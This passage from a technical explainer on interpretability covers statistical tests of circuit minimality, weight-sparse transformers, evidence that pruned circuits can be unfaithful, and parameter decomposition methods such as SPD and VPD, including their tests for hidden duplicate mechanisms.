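1. Remove one edge $e$ from the circuit $C$ and measure the average absolute change in the score, $\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)|$, where $s$ is the score on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge.
2. Add a random path from the network's input to its output, with at least one edge that the circuit lacks. Shi and colleagues call the result an inflated circuit.
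3. Remove one of the new edges at random and measure the change in the same way. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives a reference distribution for the effect of removing an irrelevant edge.
4. Take as the null hypothesis that the edge is necessary, meaning that its effect exceeds that of a random reference edge with a probability above 0.9. Count how many reference edges it beats and use a binomial test to see whether the count is too low for this hypothesis.
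5. Repeat for all $m$ edges. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, reject the null hypothesis for an edge only if its p-value is below $0.05/m$. If the test rejects it for any edge, the circuit is not minimal.

Suppose a circuit has 50 edges and there are 1,000 reference edges. The test then classifies an edge as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.001. A borderline edge beats 900 reference edges on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. An edge that beats only 850 is more than five standard deviations below that average, so the test classifies it as unnecessary. An edge that beats 880 has a p-value of about 0.02 and stays in the circuit.

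The null hypothesis favors the circuit, so passing means only that the test found no clear evidence of an unnecessary edge. A circuit passes more easily when there are fewer reference edges or more edges to test. The test also assumes that random paths are irrelevant. If some of them carry useful information, the reference effects will be too large and necessary edges may look unnecessary.

### Results for six circuits

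Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits and four that other researchers had found in trained models. The synthetic ones came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. The tests used 10,000 reference edges for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for the others.

| Circuit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R (synthetic) | Reverse a short sequence | Passes |
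| Tracr-P (synthetic) | Compute what proportion of the tokens so far are "x" | Passes |
| Induction, two-layer transformer | Continue a repeated sequence | Passes |
| Docstring, four-layer transformer | Predict the next variable name in a function's documentation | Reported as both passing and failing |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Complete a sentence with the right name | Fails |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Complete a range of years with a later year | Fails |

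The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix counts it among the failures and reports that fewer than half its edges differ significantly from the reference edges. Shi and colleagues also removed a few of its edges without making it less faithful. They explain that the reference effects in this model are all close to zero, so even an edge with a tiny effect can seem important by comparison.

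Shi and colleagues removed edges one after another from the circuits that failed, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges and stay equally faithful, and the IOI circuit could lose about a fifth. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute to interactions such as those involving the negative name movers.

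This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads matter, since a necessary head can have unnecessary connections. The tests also treat substitutes differently. Shi and colleagues remove each edge while the rest of the circuit is in place, which corresponds to an empty $K$. If a circuit contains two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one, every edge in both copies will look unnecessary. The cumulative removals are better evidence here, because they show the circuit can do without all the removed edges at once.

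The same paper also tests stricter versions of faithfulness and completeness. A circuit equivalent to the model should outscore it on about half the inputs. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. For completeness, Shi and colleagues removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining network's score still varied with the full model's, which it did for three of the four circuits. They found no such dependence for the induction circuit, but its dataset had only 40 sequences, and they did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence.

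These circuits were still much better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the full model's edges.

### A minimal circuit may not be the smallest

Suppose a network can do a task with component $A$ alone or with $B$ and $C$ together. The circuit $\{B, C\}$ passes any minimality test that removes one component at a time, because it fails if either component is removed. But $\{A\}$, which is not part of $\{B, C\}$, does the same task with one component.

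We can distinguish three standards:

- A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single component damages it.
- It is *subset-minimal* if no smaller circuit inside it does the task.
- It is *globally minimal* if no smaller circuit anywhere in the network does the task.

The circuit $\{A, -1, +1\}$ is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because it contains the smaller circuit $\{A\}$. The circuit $\{B, C\}$ is subset-minimal but not globally minimal. Removing a component sometimes improves a circuit. For example, Wang and colleagues raised the IOI circuit's score by removing the name mover L9H6. If removal never helped, every locally minimal circuit would also be subset-minimal.

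A circuit that passes a local test can also be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. If the alternative to $A$ were a chain of 100 components that all had to work, the chain would pass too.

Pruning one component at a time can lead to either circuit in the example. Starting from all three components, removing $A$ first leaves $\{B, C\}$, and neither of those can then be removed. Removing $B$ first makes it possible to remove $C$ as well, which leaves $\{A\}$. If the order is random, pruning fails to find the smallest circuit a third of the time.

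### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The example is a small case of a problem known to be hard. A network might perform $m$ checks and output 1 only if all of them succeed. Each component satisfies some of the checks, and a check succeeds if at least one of its components is present. If $n$ of a check's components are present, the network can compute the check as $1 - \text{relu}(1 - n)$, which is 0 for $n = 0$ and 1 otherwise. The output is then $\text{relu}(\text{sum of the checks} - (m-1))$.

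The example has two checks. $A$ satisfies both, while $B$ and $C$ satisfy one each. Finding the smallest circuit that outputs 1 means finding the smallest set of components that together satisfy every check. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, like computing the proximate rank. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves hardness results for different definitions of a circuit.

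A weaker guarantee holds for networks of this kind. Repeatedly adding the component that satisfies the most remaining checks produces a circuit at most about $1 + \ln m$ times as large as the smallest, where $m$ is the number of checks. For 100 checks, this factor is about 5.6. The guarantee requires that adding a component never makes the circuit worse, which is false for circuits like IOI.

A particular network may still be an easy case, and exhaustive search is possible for a small circuit, such as the one with 13 connections in *Circuit Condensation*. But testing all the subsets of a circuit proves only that it is subset-minimal. Proving by exhaustive search that no circuit of fewer than 26 heads could perform the IOI task equally well would require testing more than $10^{27}$ sets of heads from GPT-2 small.

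Several circuits may also tie for smallest. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined small networks that compute logical functions and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior. Repeating a search from different starting points can reveal alternatives, but it cannot prove that there are no others.

### Training networks to have small circuits

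Another approach is to train a network to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually reduced the number over the first half of training. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

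According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's main advantage is that it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights if we treat neurons and individual residual stream coordinates as the features.

Not all the nonzero weights are necessary, however. Gao and colleagues left each neuron at least four nonzero weights to prevent neurons from dying, and they suspect that this keeps some irrelevant neurons alive.

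They found circuits using 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. They divided each model into very small parts. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

They then trained a switch for every node, penalizing both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Switching a node off fixes its output at its average over the training text. Because a switch is either on or off, it has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. For each model and task, they ran up to 256 pruning jobs to find good settings.

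At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Removing the sparse circuits severely damaged task performance, which is evidence that the circuits were necessary.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to predict the matching closing mark.

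One circuit determines whether the model closes a nested list with one bracket or two. An attention head in the circuit estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than the circuit's low loss on the task, because the long lists were outside the data used to find the circuit.

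The nested-list circuit also contains a real case of the twin units. Two successive attention layers write highly correlated signals to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Zeroing the later layer's contribution raised the model's average loss on its training text by 0.004 nats per token, but replacing it with a linear function of the earlier layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues therefore left the later layer out of the circuit and scaled up the earlier one. The shorter circuit computes nearly the same result, although the model uses both layers.

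They had to make this change by hand because their pruning method cannot rescale some nodes to replace others. The method also left in some nodes that had a negligible effect on the loss, which they removed manually. So the automatically pruned circuits were not always even locally minimal.

### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of parameters, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but cannot take full advantage of zeros scattered throughout a matrix.

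Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones. They have begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

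### Small, readable and unfaithful

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing between "he" and "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of IOI. For deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

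The circuits were easy to read, but Drori found four signs that they did not show what the models were doing.

One concern is that pruning could find a circuit for a meaningless task. Drori tested this by changing the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for accuracy above 95%, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The larger number is somewhat reassuring, but pruning still found a circuit even though there was no reason to expect the model to contain a mechanism for the meaningless task.

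A circuit for the real pronoun task also omitted an essential step. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token back to the name, but in the pruned model the same head attended equally to every token. The pruned model still worked because its remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Individual nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node in an IOI circuit was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

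The clearest failure appeared on inputs that pruning had not used. In the simplified IOI task, the model completes a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the person named first. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of those where both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second method alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the second method and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

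Low task loss and small size therefore can't establish that a circuit is faithful. Passing a minimality test wouldn't establish it either, because a circuit that uses the second name may need all its nodes.

### How pruning can create a mechanism

Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has length 20. Dividing by the length gives a signal of $2/20 = 0.1$. If pruning leaves two of these nodes and shortens the stream to 2, the signal is still $0.2/2 = 0.1$, so the pruned circuit appears to work as well as the original with a tenth of the nodes.

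Drori prevented this by fixing the normalisation divisors at their values in the full model, which made the circuits much larger. In a larger model, the IOI circuits also generalised better to sentences with matching genders, but in a smaller model they generalised worse, so fixing the divisors does not fully solve the problem.

The choice of ablation may matter too. Gao and colleagues replaced inactive nodes with their averages, while Drori used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The evidence therefore counts more directly against Drori's version of the pruning method than against Gao and colleagues' published circuits, and it does not show that sparse training is a mistake.

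Gao and colleagues also accept that replacing nodes with averages is a weak test. A stricter test is to replace a node with any value it takes on ordinary text, which should do no harm if the node is irrelevant. They found this much harder to satisfy in early experiments. They preferred averages to values from a matched prompt because matched prompts can hide part of the mechanism. For example, if both prompts use the same variable name, swapping values between them cannot reveal the nodes that carry the name.

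A similar mismatch can occur without pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with a known mechanism to test transcoders whose features write to several layers. The transcoders could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections, which matched the model's behavior but not its computation.

One reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter pruning test. When every node outside the circuit is ablated at once, the pruning search can select a circuit for which the errors from those ablations cancel. Instead, an optimiser could search for the subset of outside nodes whose ablation does the most damage, and the circuit would have to work with that subset ablated. The subset would have to be the same for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise the optimiser could exploit random noise and make even faithful circuits fail.

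This test would change the result for the network with two constants. The circuit $\{A\}$ works when both constants are missing, but it fails if the optimiser removes −1 and leaves +1. Only $\{A, -1, +1\}$ passes, even though the constants contribute nothing when both are present. In the network where $A$ can substitute for $B$ and $C$, both $\{A\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ would still pass.

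## Splitting the weights into parts and counting those each input needs

Pruning keeps some of a network's existing units, such as heads or neurons, for one task, and usually tests the result with everything else switched off. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weight matrices into new parts and identifies which parts the network needs for each input. Its latest version also searches for the most damaging way to remove the other parts, much like the stricter pruning test proposed in reply to Drori.

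### Parts that add up to the weights

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component has a value for every weight in the network, and the components must add up to the original weights. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the $k$ components with the highest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. It also penalizes components for having high rank or spanning many layers.

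APD found the known mechanisms in three toy models, up to a small error, but storing 100 components takes 100 times as much memory as the network. The results also depended heavily on $k$, and nobody would know the right value in advance for a real model. In a toy model with 100 input features and 50 neurons, APD split the neurons' output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) found that this matrix behaves as a single mechanism of rank 50, and attributes the earlier result to a poor choice of $k$.

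Their own method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one parts, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each part reads along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$, like a piece of the singular value decomposition. But that decomposition has no more pieces than the rank of the matrix, while SPD allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which helps when features share dimensions. For example, this matrix writes three features into two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

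$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ has rank 2, so its singular value decomposition has two parts. Their output directions are perpendicular and can line up with at most one of the features, so the other two features need both parts. Splitting $W$ by columns gives three parts, which also add up to $W$. When only one feature is active, two of these parts output zero, so only one is needed.

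SPD found this kind of split in a trained model with five features in two dimensions. SPD had room for 20 parts. Five matched the columns of the matrix, and the other 15 had negligible size. When the researchers inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the model, SPD split that matrix into two parts. A mechanism of rank two therefore counts as two parts, so there can be more parts than mechanisms.

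### Causal importance

SPD replaces APD's gradients and fixed $k$ with a trained function that predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every part on every input. One should be able to shrink a part by any fraction up to $1 - g$ without changing the output. A part with $g = 0$ can therefore be removed entirely, one with $g = 0.95$ can shrink by up to 5%, and one with $g = 1$ must stay whole.

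To train these predictions, SPD runs the network with each part multiplied by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1,$$

so the mask can take any value between $g$ and 1. SPD draws $r$ at random for each part and penalises any difference from the original output. Setting every $g$ to 1 would make this penalty as small as possible, so SPD adds a second one, the importance penalty:

$$\sum_c |g_c|^p, \qquad p > 0.$$

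A part's importance then stays high only if lowering it would allow masks that damage the output.

Methods that look for sparse activations usually need $p \le 1$, because with a larger $p$ they can reduce the penalty by replacing one active feature with several weaker ones. But a penalty on causal importance doubles when a necessary part is split in two, because the output needs both halves and each has an importance near 1.

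### Why any combination must be removable

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a simpler test, removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output, is not enough.

Parts can cancel each other out, like the constants −1 and +1 in Niels and Iván's example. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test would accept an importance of 0 for both. But if both have an importance of 0, the masks may also remove just one of them, which changes the output. Both therefore have to count as important.

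The other is a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Each input $x$ in the training data gets its own component $\theta_x$, which gives the right output on $x$ and has importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. One more component, with importance 0 on every input, makes up the difference between the original weights and the sum of the others. This decomposition adds up to the weights, uses one component per input and reproduces every output when the unimportant components are all off. But one could build it without looking inside the network, so it contains no information about how the network works.

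The lookup table fails a test that requires the output to stay approximately right when any combination of unimportant components is left on. Adding $\theta_{x_2}$ to $\theta_{x_1}$ would generally change the output on $x_1$, although $\theta_{x_2}$ is supposed to be irrelevant there. In a decomposition that passes, the parts needed for $x_1$ and those needed for $x_2$ can be switched on together and still give approximately the right output on both inputs, so explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of many.

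SPD tests random combinations, so it can miss the worst ones. Suppose 200 unimportant parts each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 200 each lower it by 0.01. With random masks between 0 and 1, their total effect is typically only 0.06 in either direction. But keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones changes the logit by 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, calling the new method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). During training, the adversary uses gradient ascent to adjust each mask between $g$ and 1, making the output as wrong as possible. VPD keeps the random masks and adds a remainder to each matrix, $\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$, so that the parts and the remainder add up exactly to $W$. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove any share of it.

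VPD also penalises parts that are important often. A single rank-one part can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the network never uses together, and the importance penalty gives no reason to separate them, because one part is needed at a time either way. The extra penalty grows slightly faster than a part's frequency. If all importances are 0 or 1, a part that is important at $n$ out of $N$ positions costs

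$$\frac{n}{N}\log_2(1+n).$$

With 1,000 positions, one part that is important at 500 of them adds 4.48 to VPD's penalty, while two parts that are each important at 250 add a total of 3.99. The penalty therefore favors splitting the part in two, even though this increases the number of parts.

### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text and code called the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. Of these, 9,972 were "alive", with an average causal importance above one millionth. Each token position needed 205 parts ($g > 0$) on average, or 2.1% of the alive parts.

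Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, so representing them all exactly could take 18,432 rank-one parts. If the matrices have full rank, the living parts alone can't add up to the weights, and nearly half of the total rank lies in the dead parts and the remainder, which VPD treats as removable on practically every input. The second layer has only 848 living parts, compared with a possible total rank of 4,608.

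The table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of the parts remain. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the full model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains | Loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Parts with random masks between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
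| Only parts with $g > 0$ | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with $g > 0.5$ | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing all the parts that VPD marks as unnecessary raises the loss by 0.23 nats. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after an eighth of its training, so the removed parts together contribute something. The count of 205 needed parts therefore depends on the tolerance for error, and a stricter tolerance would probably require more. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the single importance value with a scale, so that one decomposition could provide both short, rough descriptions and longer, more accurate ones.

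They do not train on the loss with only the important parts switched on, because that would make it easy to get near-perfect scores without capturing more of the computation. This is a real concern because the function that predicts importance is powerful. The dimensions given in the paper imply that it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it describes.

The adversary's masks produce a far higher KL divergence from the original model's predictions than random masks do. The adversary searched for the worst masks on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens.

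| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than random guessing, even though the adversary removed only parts that VPD classifies as unimportant.

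The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how much the adversary matters for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers kept the parts fixed and searched twice for those needed for this prediction, once with random and adversarial masks and once without either.

| | Found without the adversary | Found with the adversary |
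|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", all other parts off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two readable pathways. One carries the fact that the princess is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely. The six parts are enough to predict "her", and they give it a higher probability than the full model does. But they can't suppress other parts that would predict something else, so they describe only a fraction of the computation. The researchers believe that all 150 parts probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped them. But some may be there only to withstand the adversary, and other parts still seem to be missing, given the probability of 0.443.

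A second prompt, "< u , v", shows that a necessary part can look removable when the rest of the model is switched off. The full model closes the bracket with a probability of 0.547, and removing a group of attention parts in the second layer lowers this to 0.015. With everything outside the explanation switched off, however, removing the same group leaves the probability near 1.

### How much robustness is enough

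Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness. When a network packs many circuits into few dimensions, each inactive circuit adds a little interference. This noise normally stays small because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, as in the example with 400 parts. An unrestricted adversary could keep the positive noise and remove the negative noise on each input. To prevent this, every inactive circuit would have to count as important, which would make the explanation very long.

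They therefore distinguish noise from systematic flaws. If one choice of masks damages the output on many inputs, the decomposition is wrong about what those inputs need. A choice that does damage only by fitting the noise on one input matters much less. So they evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that must use the same masks for every sequence in a batch.

They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but propose a practical standard. The ablations researchers are likely to perform should not break the decomposition on inputs they care about. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter only in biological texts. Those parts are very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input.

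By this standard, a KL divergence of 40.2 does not by itself disqualify the decomposition, because nobody would remove such a carefully chosen set of parts by accident. But the adversary had to make one choice for all 128 sequences, so noise on individual inputs can't easily explain the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is possible.

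### How the penalty can hide a working part

The adversary exposes parts that cancel, but not parts that can substitute for each other. The clipped network from the beginning, which returns $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ on the data, has two such units. At $x = 1$ each unit contributes 1, so either is enough. If the decomposition gives each unit its own part, with importances $g_1$ and $g_2$, the output stays at 1 under all permitted masks as long as $g_1 + g_2 \ge 1$.

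| Importances $(g_1, g_2)$ | Output always correct | Penalty with $p = 2$ | Penalty with $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Yes | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | No | 0 | 0 |

Only (1, 1) shows that both units are running, and it has the highest penalty. VPD starts training with $p = 2$, which is easier to optimise, and gradually lowers $p$ to 0.4, which comes closer to counting parts. In this example, the penalty first favors sharing the importance and later favors dropping one unit. The values (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well, so which unit is kept is arbitrary. If $h_1$ is fully on, the output is 1 whatever happens to $h_2$, so the adversary can't cause an error by changing $h_2$.

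Removing a part with an importance of 1 from the intact network may therefore leave the output unchanged, since a substitute such as $h_2$ may remain. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2025 that self-repair can also make a part causally important when the output does not depend on it.

A part with an importance of 0 can still be active. The 2026 paper measures how strongly a part responds to an input as $\|U_c\|\,(V_c \cdot x)$, and by this measure $h_2$ is as active as $h_1$. Looking for unimportant parts with strong responses could therefore reveal some hidden duplicates. It would also turn up many parts that aren't duplicates, because features that share dimensions cause responses that have no effect on the output.

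Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, expect that a decomposition can miss a mechanism wherever two mechanisms feed the same saturated softmax. Suppose each mechanism adds 10 to the logit of the right token, and the only other token has a logit of 0. The right token's probability is almost exactly 1 with both mechanisms and still 0.99995 with one, so the decomposition can drop one with almost no loss of accuracy. Someone who then tried to erase the fact these mechanisms encode by removing the part the decomposition kept would leave the dropped mechanism working.

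### A test for hidden duplicates

Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a targeted form of parameter decomposition that needs less compute and explains the network's behavior only on a chosen set of inputs. It leaves the rest of the weights in a remainder, which it doesn't split further. On the target inputs, the adversary can remove any share of this remainder, so the parts have to reproduce the output by themselves. On other text, the remainder stays fully on and the importance penalty also applies. Mechanisms that the target inputs don't need therefore move into the remainder, and a dropped duplicate would too.

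Their test for hidden duplicates removes a part $X$ from two different networks. One is the full model, and the other is the reduced circuit, which consists only of the parts that are active on the target inputs. For each network $B$, they compute the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(M \,\|\, B \setminus X) - \text{KL}(M \,\|\, B)\big]$$

over the inputs on which $X$ is active, where $M$ is the original model. If a duplicate of $X$ is hidden outside the circuit, removing $X$ should do more damage in the circuit than in the full model.

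In the softmax example, removing one mechanism from the full model increases the KL divergence by only 0.00005. But if the circuit contains only that mechanism, removing it lowers the right token's probability to 0.5 and increases the divergence by 0.69. (This comparison resembles the completeness test for circuits, with a single part removed.)

The test is reliable only under two conditions:

1. Removing the part from the full model must do almost no damage, so the compensation has to be nearly complete. Otherwise the ablation can derail the model, and the two divergences are no longer comparable.
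2. Removing the part from the circuit must do measurable damage, so that there is a clear difference to detect.

Vigouroux and Sharkey flag a part if the divergence increases by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit. Only a small fraction of parts meet both conditions.

As a check, they built a toy model that was sure to contain duplicates. Its input is a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and the model has to copy the number to the second position. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer that both depend on. During training, they dropped each attention layer's contribution with a probability of 0.4 but always kept at least one, so each attention layer had to learn to copy the number by itself.

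They then ran the test on this model and on two decompositions of language models trained on the Pile:

| Model | Target inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Numbers to copy | Many attention parts have a duplicate in the remainder |
| Four-layer model | CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages | Preliminary evidence that some duplicates are missing |
| Twelve-layer model | "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" | Appears to capture all the relevant computation |

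The researchers knew that both layers of the toy model had learned to copy, so the result confirms that the penalty can drop mechanisms the network uses. The evidence for CSS is weaker, because a part may also matter more in a circuit when fewer other parts remain to contribute to the output, even if none of the missing parts is a duplicate. The test also can't distinguish a duplicate that was already running from a backup that takes over only after the ablation.

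The test can also miss duplicates because self-repair is often incomplete. A duplicate that restores only half of the lost output would fail the first condition. On the numpy prompt, removing a part often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit, so the test provides little information about those parts.

An editing experiment provides better evidence for the numpy and pandas prompts. The twelve-layer decomposition has 248 parts, some of which matter for only one of the two prompts. With these parts removed, the model could no longer complete "import numpy as" with "np" or "import pandas as" with "pd". If the rest of the model had contained a complete duplicate, it should still have produced the completion. On other text, the KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01, so removing these parts was safe by the practical standard that Bushnaq and colleagues propose.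 But these are short memorised sequences, and more general knowledge may be stored in more than one place.

The problem also affects decompositions of whole models, and Vigouroux and Sharkey note that nobody has addressed it there either. In a whole-model decomposition, though, a dropped duplicate may remain as a part that is important on other inputs.

### Why the same prompts gave 77 parts and 1,708

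Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the four-layer model for the numpy and pandas prompts and found 77 parts. In VPD's decomposition of the same model, these prompts activate 1,708 parts, about 22 times as many.

They attribute the difference to merging. Suppose two parts of the same matrix always respond together on the target inputs, with constant strengths $a$ and $b$. Their combined output is

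$$a\,U_1 + b\,U_2,$$

which is always the same vector. A single rank-one part can write this vector, so a decomposition that sees only these inputs has no reason to separate the two. On more varied text, their strengths would change independently, and one part could no longer replace both. With only two prompts of three tokens each, there is very little variation to keep parts separate.

The 77 parts therefore do not show that the other 1,631 are redundant, since one merged part can do the work of many. Some of the difference could also come from dropped duplicates. The test for hidden duplicates can't rule this out, because it covered the numpy and pandas prompts only in the twelve-layer model.

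What a count means depends on the target inputs, but the results are fairly consistent for a given set of inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model separately for each prompt, 69 of the 77 parts had a close match in at least one of the new decompositions. Of these, 18 had a match only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas decomposition, and 32 in both.

The CSS decomposition of the same model has 1,638 parts, compared with 9,972 living parts in the full decomposition, and took about 7% as much computation. A model made of only these 1,638 parts stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence is at least 2 on every other language. Many of the parts are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey could not remove all of them without damaging the model's other abilities.

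### Sparse factors

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix as a product $W \approx AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros, without predicting causal importance. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form a rank-one unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. They fit the factors to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, then rank the units by their estimated effect on a task.

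They test whether a selected set of units is sufficient by keeping those units and replacing the activations of all others with their averages. They test whether the set is necessary by replacing the selected units' activations instead and keeping the others. The second test can reveal a substitute that the importance penalty would hide. In the clipped network at $x = 1$, only a set that includes both $h_1$ and $h_2$ passes both tests.

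The ranking uses logit differences instead of probabilities, so two mechanisms that both raise the right token's logit can both score highly, even if either alone would bring that token's probability close to 1. But the scores are still gradient estimates, so they can miss mechanisms that feed a saturated softmax inside an attention layer.

Yan and colleagues compared their method with others on tasks such as indirect object identification, mostly by replacing one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and in larger Qwen models. Among replacements that predicted text equally well, theirs typically reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections than transcoders or a modified version of VPD. It also needed less than 1% as much data. The original version of VPD did not predict text well enough to be included. These results are for single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues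 designed VPD to decompose whole models. Replacing a single matrix also can't reveal which parts of other layers duplicate its function, although in a further experiment Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small.

One variant of the method uses no text and minimises $\|W - AB\|_F^2$, the error in the weights themselves. Like a ranking by singular values, this ignores how often each input direction occurs, so it can be less accurate on common ones.
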